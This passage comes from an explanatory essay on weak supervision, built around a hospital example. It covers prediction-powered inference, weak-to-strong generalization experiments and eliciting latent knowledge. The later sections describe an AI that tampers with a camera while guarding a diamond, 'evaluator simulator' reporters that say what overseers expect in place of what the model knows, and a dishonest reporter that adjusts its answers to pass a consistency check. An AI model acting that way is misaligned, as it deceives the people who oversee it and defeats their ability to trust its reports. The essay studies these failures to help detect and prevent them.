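So far the hospital has used expert labels mainly to choose whom to test. They can also make the estimate itself more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap labels with a few verified ones. Their estimate of an average is

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The first sum runs over N cases that have only a label f. The second runs over n verified cases, for which the truth y is also known. The formula adds the average correction on the verified cases to the average label on the N unverified cases. It was developed for machine predictions, but f can also be an expert's judgment. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

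Suppose a group of hospitals has majority votes for 10,000 patients, in the same proportions as the thousand, and the votes class 22.7 percent as ill. The group draws another 400 patients at random, collects the experts' votes on them and tests them all. The experts called 39 of the ill patients healthy and two of the healthy ones ill, so the average correction is (39 − 2)/400, or 9.3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

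22.7 + 9.3 = 32 percent

which is the true rate. The 95 percent margin of error is 3.1 points, compared with 4.6 points from the 400 tests alone. Without the expert labels, the group would need about 860 tests to be as precise. The labels help even though they are biased, because the experts' mistakes vary less from patient to patient than illness itself does.

If the cheap labels are bad enough, using them makes the estimate less precise than using the verified cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the cheap labels by a weight λ in both sums and choosing λ to minimise the variance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the cheap labels are biased. But λ has to be estimated from the data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for a method that estimates λ on separate parts of the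 verified sample: cheap labels improve precision only if their correlation with the truth exceeds about 0.21 with 50 verified cases, or 0.06 with 500.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, stress two conditions that the data can rarely confirm. First, the verified cases must come from the same population as the rest. If the chance of verification depends on the outcome, every method they tested gives biased answers, including the one that uses only verified cases. Second, the predictor must not be trained on the cases used to correct it. A model makes smaller errors on its training cases than on new ones, so the correction comes out too small. In their test on housing prices, violating this second condition produced confidence intervals that were too narrow.

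### Correcting each patient's prediction

The group of hospitals now knows that 32 percent of its patients are ill, but not which of the patients the experts called healthy are ill. Adding 9.3 percentage points to every patient's predicted risk would correct the average without changing any decisions. The atypical patients' predicted risk would rise from 12 to 21 percent, and the model would still call them healthy.

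The correction has to depend on the patient's record. About 80 of the 400 tested patients are atypical, and their average correction is 48 points, which raises their estimated risk from 12 to 60 percent. The standard error of that correction is again about 6 points. For a group that makes up 1 percent of patients, only about four of the 400 tests would be relevant, so the correction would be little more than a guess.

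Developers usually don't know in advance how to divide patients into groups, but they can build the correction into training. Song and colleagues give the general formula, in which the training penalty is

(average penalty against cheap labels) − (average excess on verified cases)

The excess is the penalty against the expert label minus the penalty against the truth. If the model can treat atypical patients separately, this penalty is smallest when it predicts a 60 percent risk for them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers the case where no predictor exists yet. It trains one on the verified cases in several rounds, each leaving out a different part of the sample, and measures the errors on the part left out.

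### Learning which labels to trust

Another way to use verified cases is to learn from them which cheap labels are reliable. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did this for language models, with a small model as the weak supervisor and usually a larger one as the student:

1. The supervisor answers questions whose correct answers are known.
2. A small neural network learns to predict whether each answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.
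3. The supervisor answers new questions, and the network scores each answer.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that supervisors and students answered correctly. Each row compares equally large sets of training questions.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | After random supervisor labels | After trusted labels | After true labels |
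|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels came close to true labels in most of the experiments, and in some they did better. In chess, they did better partly because some moves the data set counts as wrong are stronger than its official solution. The selected puzzles were also easier than average, which seemed to help smaller students. In the experiment in the last row, however, the method left much of the gap open.

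The network doesn't need verified answers from the test it will be used on. For the general-knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five others. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice to chess. It could therefore miss a blind spot that appears only in the new data. The researchers also warn that the filter may amplify biases in the supervisor's internal representations.

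Filtering also handles shared errors poorly because it removes doubtful labels without replacing them. Suppose that only 80 of the 200 atypical patients were ill and the experts recognised 16 of them. The label "healthy" would then be right for 120 of the other 184 patients, or 65 percent. A filter with a 90 percent reliability threshold would discard all 184 and keep the 16 correct "ill" labels. This would recreate the problem of selective labels, since a student trained on the remaining data would learn to label every atypical patient as ill, though most are healthy. A hospital could avoid this by testing some of the patients whose labels it discards and adding the results to the training data.

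### Judges no better than the model they test

Developers also need verified cases to measure how good a finished model is. To save money, they often have another model judge thousands of answers and use a few verified answers to correct the judge's average score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this method at most halves the number of verified answers needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

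Their argument starts from ρ, the correlation between the true marks (right or wrong) and the judge's marks. However many answers the judge marks, no unbiased method can make the verified answers worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's marks are wrong at least as often as the model's answers are. The factor is therefore at most 2. A very accurate judge doesn't escape the limit if the model is at least as accurate, because the errors the judge is supposed to count are then as rare as the judge's own.

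In the example of the thousand patients, experts take the place of the judge. The model trained on the truth is correct for 92.0 percent of patients, and the majority vote for 89.7 percent. Here ρ² is 0.39 and the factor is 1.6, so a hospital that would need 1,000 tests to measure the model's accuracy without expert labels would need about 610 with them. The labels helped more with estimating how many patients are ill, because the experts are better at recognising illness than at recognising the errors of a model that outperforms them.

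In experiments on two standard benchmarks, the factor stayed below 2 with yes-or-no marks, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for one other model when the judge gave probabilities instead. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of model.

The limit also assumes that the method draws the verified answers uniformly at random and doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge errs. Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the questions into groups rarely helped by more than a factor of two either. The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could make each verified answer worth up to four. The theorem applies only to measuring a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how much a student can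 learn from weak labels.

### Verified cases needed to choose between supervisors

Training often requires deciding how much to rely on each of several supervisors. Li and Cai calculate how many verified cases ("anchors") are needed to decide this. One would be enough to tell apart the two worlds in their earlier example, where the truth has opposite signs. Usually there are many more possibilities, and the verified cases must be used to estimate a few unknown numbers.

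With m supervisors there are at most m − 1 such numbers, because only the differences between the students they would produce affect the choice. If d is the number of directions that remain unresolved, σ² the variance of the noise in the verified labels and n the number of verified cases, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is about

σ² × d / n

With five supervisors, a noise variance of 1 and 100 verified cases, the formula gives an extra error of 0.04. In simulations with d set to 2, 4 and 8, the extra error times n/σ² was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65, close to the predicted values of 2, 4 and 8. The extra error doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation, so a few verified cases can suffice even for a student with many parameters. If the developer knows exactly how the supervisors were trained, d can be smaller than m − 1.

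The number of verified cases needed can also depend less on the number of supervisors than on how their uncertainties overlap. Li and Cai simulated many simultaneous decisions about whether a student would improve on its training labels. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 verified cases were enough for either 2 or 256 decisions. When each decision depended on a different quantity, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

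With enough verified cases, the weak labels become unnecessary. If the best blend of supervisors still leaves the student with an avoidable error R, and learning the task from scratch means estimating D numbers, the advantage of blending ends near

n = σ² × (D − d) / R

For a noise variance of 1, D = 100, d = 1 and R = 0.1, the threshold is 990 verified cases. With more, a student trained on the verified cases alone would do better than the best blend, though a developer could also use those cases to correct the blend's remaining error. R is unknown in practice, so the formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for deciding how many cases to verify.

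These results cover linear students with squared error, and the experiments use only artificial data. They also assume that the verified cases include every important kind of case. Li and Cai find that, for a rare group, part of the unavoidable loss is proportional to the chance that a random sample misses the group. A hospital concerned about a particular group can reduce this chance by deliberately testing more of that group's members.

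### Testing people who seem healthy

Auditing a blind spot means testing people doctors have no reason to test, and a large American trial shows that this is possible. Doctors check for prostate cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood, and examining the prostate by touch. They rarely take a biopsy if both results are normal. *Update on Screening for Urological Malignancies* explains that this makes the PSA test appear to catch a larger share of cancers than it does.

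The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial enrolled 18,882 men aged 55 or over with normal test results to find out whether the drug finasteride prevents the disease. According to *Associations Between Polymorphisms in Genes Related to Oxidative Stress and DNA Repair*, its doctors recommended a biopsy after seven years to every man not yet diagnosed, whatever his test results. In the placebo group, 24.4 percent turned out to have cancer. *Getting It Right* reports that more than half of the men with cancer had normal PSA levels and examinations throughout. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* reports cancer in about 15 percent of men with a normal examination and a PSA level below 4.0, the traditional cut-off for a biopsy.

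The trial also shows how hard verification can be. It took seven years, and biopsies are unpleasant and can cause infections. Men could decline the biopsy, and people who accept a test may differ from those who refuse. If ten of the hospital's 50 randomly chosen patients refused and 22 of the other 40 were ill, the illness rate in the atypical group could be from 51 to 68 percent, before allowing for chance.

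A biopsy is also an imperfect measurement. Doctors took at least six small samples from each prostate, and such samples can miss a tumour. Two pathologists examined the tissue and a third settled their disagreements, so the final label was still an expert judgment, though based on much better evidence than a PSA level. *Getting It Right* points out that some prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. If the target is cancer that needs treatment, the biopsy result is only a proxy, and the PSA test may miss fewer of these cancers than the trial's figures suggest.

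An invasive test such as an angiogram is even harder to justify for someone whom every doctor considers healthy. That person takes a risk mainly to benefit future patients, though about 27 of the 50 people in the hospital's sample would also learn that they need treatment. A safer test with known error rates can sometimes replace the invasive one. About 120 of the cheap blood tests from the earlier example, corrected for their error rates, would be as informative as 50 perfect tests.

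This works only if the safer test is wrong no more often in the blind spot than elsewhere. A hospital that asked a sixth cardiologist with the same training to review the 50 patients would probably find no errors. The average correction would then be zero, with a small standard error, and the hospital would become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

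## Whether a stronger model outgrows its supervisors' errors

A large AI model, unlike a sixth cardiologist with the same training, can draw on more than one profession's knowledge, including autopsy studies and statistics on causes of death. It might need the hospital's expert labels only to learn which question the hospital is asking, and could then answer correctly even where the labels are wrong. Researchers use the term **weak-to-strong generalization** for cases where a student outperforms the weak supervisor that labelled its training data.

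### Small models in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment. They worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation, they had a small language model supervise a large one:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions.
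2. Train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to measure how well it can do.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the copy 90 percent and the student 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy.

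The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is correct, students typically recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but more than 40 percent when the two models were close in size. Some large students with much weaker chess supervisors did worse than the same model without this training. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

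With unlimited data, a model that simply fits its labels would reproduce the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, and recover nothing. These students, however, started with a lot of knowledge and trained only briefly. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned more of the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, and further training can undo some of the benefit.

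### Mixing in the student's own opinion

To discourage the student from copying mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence term" to the training penalty. In effect, it replaces each label with a blend of the supervisor's opinion and the student's:

(1 − α)w + αs

Here w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and s is 1 if the student currently leans towards yes and 0 if towards no. The weight α rises from 0 to as much as 0.75 during the first fifth of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median recovered share on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. With smaller students, adding the term gave slightly worse results than ordinary training.

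Suppose the hospital used this method on its atypical patients, whom the experts call ill 12 percent of the time. If the student leans towards "ill" when α is 0.75, its training target is

0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 = 78 percent

If the student's prediction leans towards "healthy", the target is 3 percent. The confidence term therefore strengthens the student's existing prediction. This helps only if what the student learned about these patients before this training is correct and survives the early part of training, when the experts' labels have more weight.

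The method also depends on how common each answer is. Half the answers in the language tasks were yes, so Burns and colleagues set the student's cut-off so that half of each batch counted as yes. For other data, they recommend estimating the share from the supervisor's labels, which may contain the shared error. The majority vote labels 22.7 percent of the hospital's patients ill, or 227 in a thousand. If the student ranks the 200 ordinary ill patients highest, only 27 others fall above the cut-off, and the confidence term pushes most of the 200 atypical patients towards "healthy".

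Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried the confidence term on openly available models and got mixed results. The table shows the percentage of the gap that a 14-billion-parameter student recovered with each of two supervisors. A negative number means the student did worse than its supervisor.

| Task | GPT-2, labels only | GPT-2, with confidence term | Qwen-1.8B, labels only | Qwen-1.8B, with confidence term |
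|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 46 | 61 | 45 | 59 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 4 | −11 | 18 | 33 |
| Everyday reasoning | 21 | 27 | 21 | 21 |

Lang and colleagues instead train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from an adjusted version of the supervisor's label. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this recovered 65, 15 and 35 percent of the gap on the three tasks. Like the trust scores of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the method needs some questions with known answers, though these can come from other data sets.

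### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how the kind of error in the labels affects the student. One experiment used a language model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The student could use all of the activations, while each supervisor could use only the first 10 to 1,000. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it was little more accurate than its labels. When the researchers instead placed the same number of mistakes at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

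They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels of the supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before they added the mistakes. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the model does in the example of the thousand patients.

In another experiment, every set of labels had the same accuracy, but the errors fell on different questions, such as random ones, the longest ones, or those the large model could answer most confidently. The recovered share varied enormously. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the longest questions were mislabelled, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes. A profession's blind spot is probably more like the errors on long questions than the random errors, because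 its cases share a recognisable feature, such as a blocked artery without ST elevation.

In the last experiment, the researchers included the supervisor's answer in every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The student could match its label just by repeating that answer. The average recovered share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, and results varied widely between tasks.

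Human errors may be closer to this extreme than a small model's errors are. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But a language model gets little practice predicting the mistakes of smaller models and a great deal predicting what people write, and future models will probably be even better at predicting people. A student might therefore easily learn what its human supervisors would say and become an evaluator simulator. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

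### Errors the student can represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use geometry to explain which errors a student drops. We can picture each possible set of predictions as a point in a room, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The student can reach only points on the floor, because it can only combine features it learned in earlier training. We assume the truth is also on the floor. The supervisor's labels may be above the floor, because some of their mistakes can't be expressed with the student's features.

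Training moves the student to the point on the floor closest to the labels, which is directly below them. The table shows three supervisors, each five metres from the truth.

| Position of the labels | Supervisor's squared error | Squared distance from student to labels | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres across, 4 up | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 4 metres across, 3 up | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 metres across, on the floor | 25 | 0 | 25 |

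By Pythagoras's theorem, the last two numbers in each row add up to the supervisor's error. The student therefore improves on its supervisor by exactly the amount in the third column, which Charikar and colleagues call the "misfit". They prove that the improvement is at least this large whenever the student's possible predictions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two possible predictions is also possible. The set is convex, for example, when developers train only the last layer of a network. In their experiments, the improvement closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the logarithmic penalty used in classification.

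A model that reads ECGs can easily learn the mistaken rule that a patient without ST elevation has no blocked artery. A profession that follows this rule is like the supervisor in the last row, and a student trained on its labels inherits the whole error. A tired doctor's slips are above the floor because nothing in the record predicts them, so the student can't learn to repeat them. The misfit between the student and its labels can't be used to detect the blind spot, because it is zero when the student copies the rule exactly and would also be zero if the labels were perfect and the student could match them.

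The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises analyses of this kind for relying on such assumptions without explaining why the student usually has to be larger than its supervisor. Li and Cai drop the assumption. For a student that moves to the nearest point it can represent, they find that the improvement equals

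(squared error the student can't represent) − (squared part of the truth it can't represent)

This explains why a student in the earlier example did worse than its supervisor. The student could represent all of the supervisor's error, but the truth depended on a feature the student couldn't use.

Li and Cai also compare two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A hospital therefore could not predict the student's error from its experts' accuracy alone. Such numbers arise, for instance, if the supervisor's error has parts of size 4 and 1, and the student can't represent a part of the truth of size 2. A student that inherits only the smaller part of the supervisor's error has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that inherits only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6.

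A more flexible student is therefore not always better. Extra features help if they capture more of the truth, but hurt if they mainly capture the experts' mistakes. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models. The student copies all of the teacher's errors within the part of the problem it learns. Where the teacher can't represent the truth, the student matches the teacher by discarding information it could have learned, which limits how well it can do.

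### Refined labels can keep the bias

Developers can also have the student improve the labels before training on them. In "label refinement", the student reads a question along with other questions that the supervisor has answered, and writes a new answer as the label. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, neither refinement nor direct training on weak labels converges on the truth, however much data there is.

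They assume that a language model has learned several ways of answering and infers from the context which one to use. Suppose a model has learned two ways to read an ECG, one that looks for a blocked artery and one that applies the millimetre criteria. The hospital wants the first. After reading some labelled examples, the model assigns a 70 percent probability to that being the intended task, so about 30 percent of its refined labels follow the millimetre criteria. More examples from the same cardiologists may not help. If the cardiologists follow the criteria whenever the two methods disagree, each example where they disagree lowers that probability.

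Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge on the truth, but they present it as an ideal that may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their proof that refinement has no general guarantee of removing bias depends on a simplified account of how language models choose answers. Refined labels may still be much better than the originals, and earlier experiments with refinement were promising.

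### Supervisors who learned from different cases

Experts can share errors because they learned from cases unlike the ones they now judge, as when dermatologists train mostly on images of light skin. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine. The paper studies a similar situation in which supervisor models learn from correctly labelled images, then label images from other places or times for a stronger student model.

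The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. In the first row, the supervisor labelled images like those it had learned from.

| Images | Supervisor | Student | Student with confidence term | Student trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife, other camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 94.8 |
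| Tissue samples, other hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, other years | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 59.7 |

The student recovered about 60 percent of the gap on everyday photographs but an average of only 1.8 percent on the three shifted sets, or 2.8 percent with the confidence term. A separate test used photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as noise or blur, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them. Language tasks were less affected. When the supervisor had learned from other people's product reviews, students recovered between 11 and 50 percent of the gap. On American medical exam questions, a small supervisor trained on Indian exams was right 25.7 percent of the time. Its much larger student was right 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent when trained on true labels.

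Jeon and colleagues propose using several supervisors and learning during training how much weight to give each one. With three supervisors, this raised the average recovered share on the shifted images from 10 percent with equal weights to 16 percent. The method usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without using any true labels. But it first trains the student only on cases where all the supervisors agree. In the hospital, these would include all 200 atypical patients, 96 of whom would have the same wrong label from every supervisor. In most of the experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random starting settings, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human experts.

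An expert may also rely on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it, such as redness as a sign of inflammation. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* using four sets of images. One set mostly shows water birds on water and land birds on land. A supervisor that learns from these images may rely partly on the background and misclassify the minority of birds in an unusual setting.

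Balancing the student's training data helped only when the supervisor had also learned from balanced images. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced images, the student's advantage over it shrank as the share of minority images in the student's data grew from 5 percent or less to one half. One likely reason is that such a supervisor labels minority images least accurately, so a balanced set contains more of its mistakes. A hospital that adds patients from groups its doctors often mislabel to the training data will therefore probably benefit little if the same doctors label them.

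Liu and colleagues improve results by training the student a second time, using only the images it is most confident about and a penalty that is more tolerant of wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by an average of 4 to 12 percent depending on the data set. When the supervisor is biased, the selection works partly by removing minority images, so the student has to apply what it learned from typical images to the minority. That could plausibly work for a bird that looks much the same on any background, but less plausibly for a blocked artery that produces a different pattern on the ECG.

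Burns and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before. Training a model on correct labels for cases experts understand may likewise do little to improve its performance on cases they don't understand.

### From small models to human experts

These experiments show that a student can be much more accurate than its labels, but they are weak evidence that it can overcome an error shared by a whole profession. The supervisors had usually learned from correct answers and made mistakes because they were small models or met unfamiliar cases. Cardiologists who follow the millimetre criteria miss blockages because of the rule itself, and a capable student can learn that rule from their labels and miss the same blockages.

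Another problem is that some of the "true" labels were human judgments. The chatbot task used people's preferences, and some of the language tasks asked for moral judgments. A student that recovered the whole gap on these tasks might still share those people's errors. Chess is a better test in this respect because good moves don't depend on the labellers' opinions, but the chess results were mixed.

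The student's prior knowledge may help less with a blind spot than with ordinary questions. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had probably read about many of the test questions during earlier training. To test whether this explained their results, they used an image model pretrained without labels. It still recovered 42 percent of the gap, so a student doesn't need to have seen the answers. For medical questions, though, the profession whose labels are in doubt wrote much of the relevant text. A language model therefore has the best chance of correcting errors that somebody has already noticed or that other evidence in its training data contradicts.

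Today's models know more than those of 2023, but they are probably also better at predicting what experts would say, so it is unclear whether they would inherit fewer errors. A more direct test would use human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren label questions for a strong model. A hospital could train a medically knowledgeable model on cardiologists' readings, then check its predictions against the angiograms of patients whose blockages the cardiologists missed.

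A student that repeats its supervisors' mistakes may still contain the information needed to correct them. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. The classifier was right 72 percent of the time on the original model and 78 percent after the model had trained on weak labels, so the weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82 percent. A hospital might therefore train a model on its many expert labels first and then use verified cases to correct it, provided that those cases include the kinds of patients the experts mislabel.

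## Models that learn to predict their evaluator

A model trained on cardiologists' readings may have learned enough about hearts to detect a blocked artery, yet answer "open" because a cardiologist would. **Eliciting latent knowledge** is the problem of getting such a model to report what it knows, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. In this literature, a model "knows" a fact if its internal calculations contain the fact and use it to make predictions.

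### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many plans, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans with good-looking videos would stop a robber, but others would let the robber take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that false picture correctly, the system must in some form represent the fact that the camera will stop showing the real room.

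The developers therefore add a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- An honest reporter looks up what the system has worked out about the diamond and translates it into human terms.
- An evaluator simulator works out what a person who watched the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

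The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they fit the training data equally well. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

### Predictable mistakes favour the simulator

If the labellers make predictable mistakes, the two reporters no longer fit the labels equally well. Suppose cardiologists label 1,000 ECGs and call ten blocked arteries "open" because the trace shows no ST elevation. An honest model that recognises all ten blockages matches 990 labels, and a simulator that predicts the cardiologists' labels matches all 1,000. If the cardiologists also make 50 random slips on other ECGs, neither model can predict those, and the scores fall to 940 and 950. The random slips lower both scores equally, so the simulator still matches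 ten more labels because of the shared error.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this pressure. One is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. The simulator would then gain nothing by copying arbitrary choices between reasonable answers, but this wouldn't help with a blind spot, where experts are confident and wrong. Another is to have an AI critic point out how the person might be mistaken. A critic that mentioned blockages without ST elevation might persuade a cardiologist to withhold judgment, which would remove the bad label.

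Developers could also search for a few labels that strongly push the model towards simulating the evaluator, and check or discard them. This works best if mistakes are rare, but a blind spot causes many similar mistakes. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data training needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, developers can tolerate error rates well below 1 in 10,000.

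Christiano and colleagues regard faulty labels as the easier part of the problem. Even perfect labels might produce the simulator, and a training method that reliably favoured honesty would also tolerate a few wrong labels.

### Two theorems

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both halves of this argument. They call an answer honest if the model assigns it the highest probability, so an honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but wrong. The evaluator gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

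The theorem about faulty feedback concerns "learnable" mistakes. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the model can observe, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. In the hospital example, the experts' mistakes on atypical patients are learnable, because 60 percent of these patients are ill but the experts call only 12 percent ill. A model that answers "healthy" for them therefore earns the reward 88 percent of the time. The experts' mistakes on ordinary patients are not learnable, because they are random and the true answer still earns the reward 90 percent of the time.

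Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model is an evaluator simulator. A fully capable model gives the answers with the highest expected reward under every change in circumstances. Most of the proof follows directly from that definition. The rest relies on an earlier result that such a model must have an accurate picture of how its environment works, so when it gives the evaluator's wrong answer, that answer contradicts the model's own picture.

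The other theorem assumes that the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other situation. It also assumes that the training method does not favor one model over another when both do equally well in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluator simulator. The proof compares a model that aims to say what is true with one that aims to say what the evaluator would conclude. Both models give the same answers in training and earn full reward, but their answers differ wherever the evaluator errs.

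The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. The paper's summary states more broadly that no training strategy based only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce honesty, and it omits the premise of indifference. The theorem depends heavily on that premise. If training can produce any model that earns full reward, and a simulator earns full reward, it follows immediately that training can produce a simulator.

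### Which premises real training might violate

In the theorems, feedback depends only on the model's answers. Developers who could read a model's beliefs could instead reward answers that match them. Friedl and colleagues suggest researching this kind of feedback, which would depend on how well people can interpret a model's internal calculations.

Indifference is harder to assess. Real training favors some patterns over others. For example, neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so their theorem still applies to training that favors simplicity unless the developers have reason to think that honesty is simpler.

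Honest reporting may not be simpler than simulating people's judgments. Christiano and colleagues give the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Suppose an AI system tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are on in each large square and think in terms of a few kinds of object. An honest reporter has to identify the exact pattern of cells that corresponds to each object, while a simulator needs only the people's rules for interpreting the totals. The larger the patterns, the more complicated honest reporting becomes compared with simulation. Similarly, for ECGs, "no ST elevation, so no blockage" is a much simpler rule than one that recognises every blockage.

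In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models often corrected a weak supervisor's mistakes, but when the question included the supervisor's answer, they mostly repeated it.

Developers can try to make training favor honesty. Christiano and colleagues propose looking for inconsistencies that a simulator would produce. Suppose the vault system plans an action and correctly estimates a 49 percent chance that it leads to camera tampering and a 1 percent chance that it stops the robber. About half of the system's predicted videos then show a safe diamond. A person who doesn't understand the action would think such a video equally likely to result from tampering or a real rescue.

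| Reporter's answers over many predictions | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Evaluator simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

If tampering and rescue were unrelated, the simulator's figures would imply that both happen about 6 percent of the time. The honest reporter's figures are consistent with the two being unrelated, since 1 percent of 49 percent is about 0.5 percent. Developers could therefore penalise the simulator's pattern. But Christiano and colleagues also describe how a dishonest reporter could pass the test by first simulating the person and then adjusting its answers to remove the suspicious correlation.

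The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires a model to be optimal everywhere, and real models are not. A model can't copy an evaluator's mistakes if it can't predict them, but this limit gives less protection as models improve, because a more capable model can predict more of the mistakes.

Relaxing other premises probably wouldn't help. The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the model's answer affects only its reward, but a real chatbot can also influence the person who judges it. Both theorems assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If they don't, it is harder even to define an honest answer.

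### Models trained for approval

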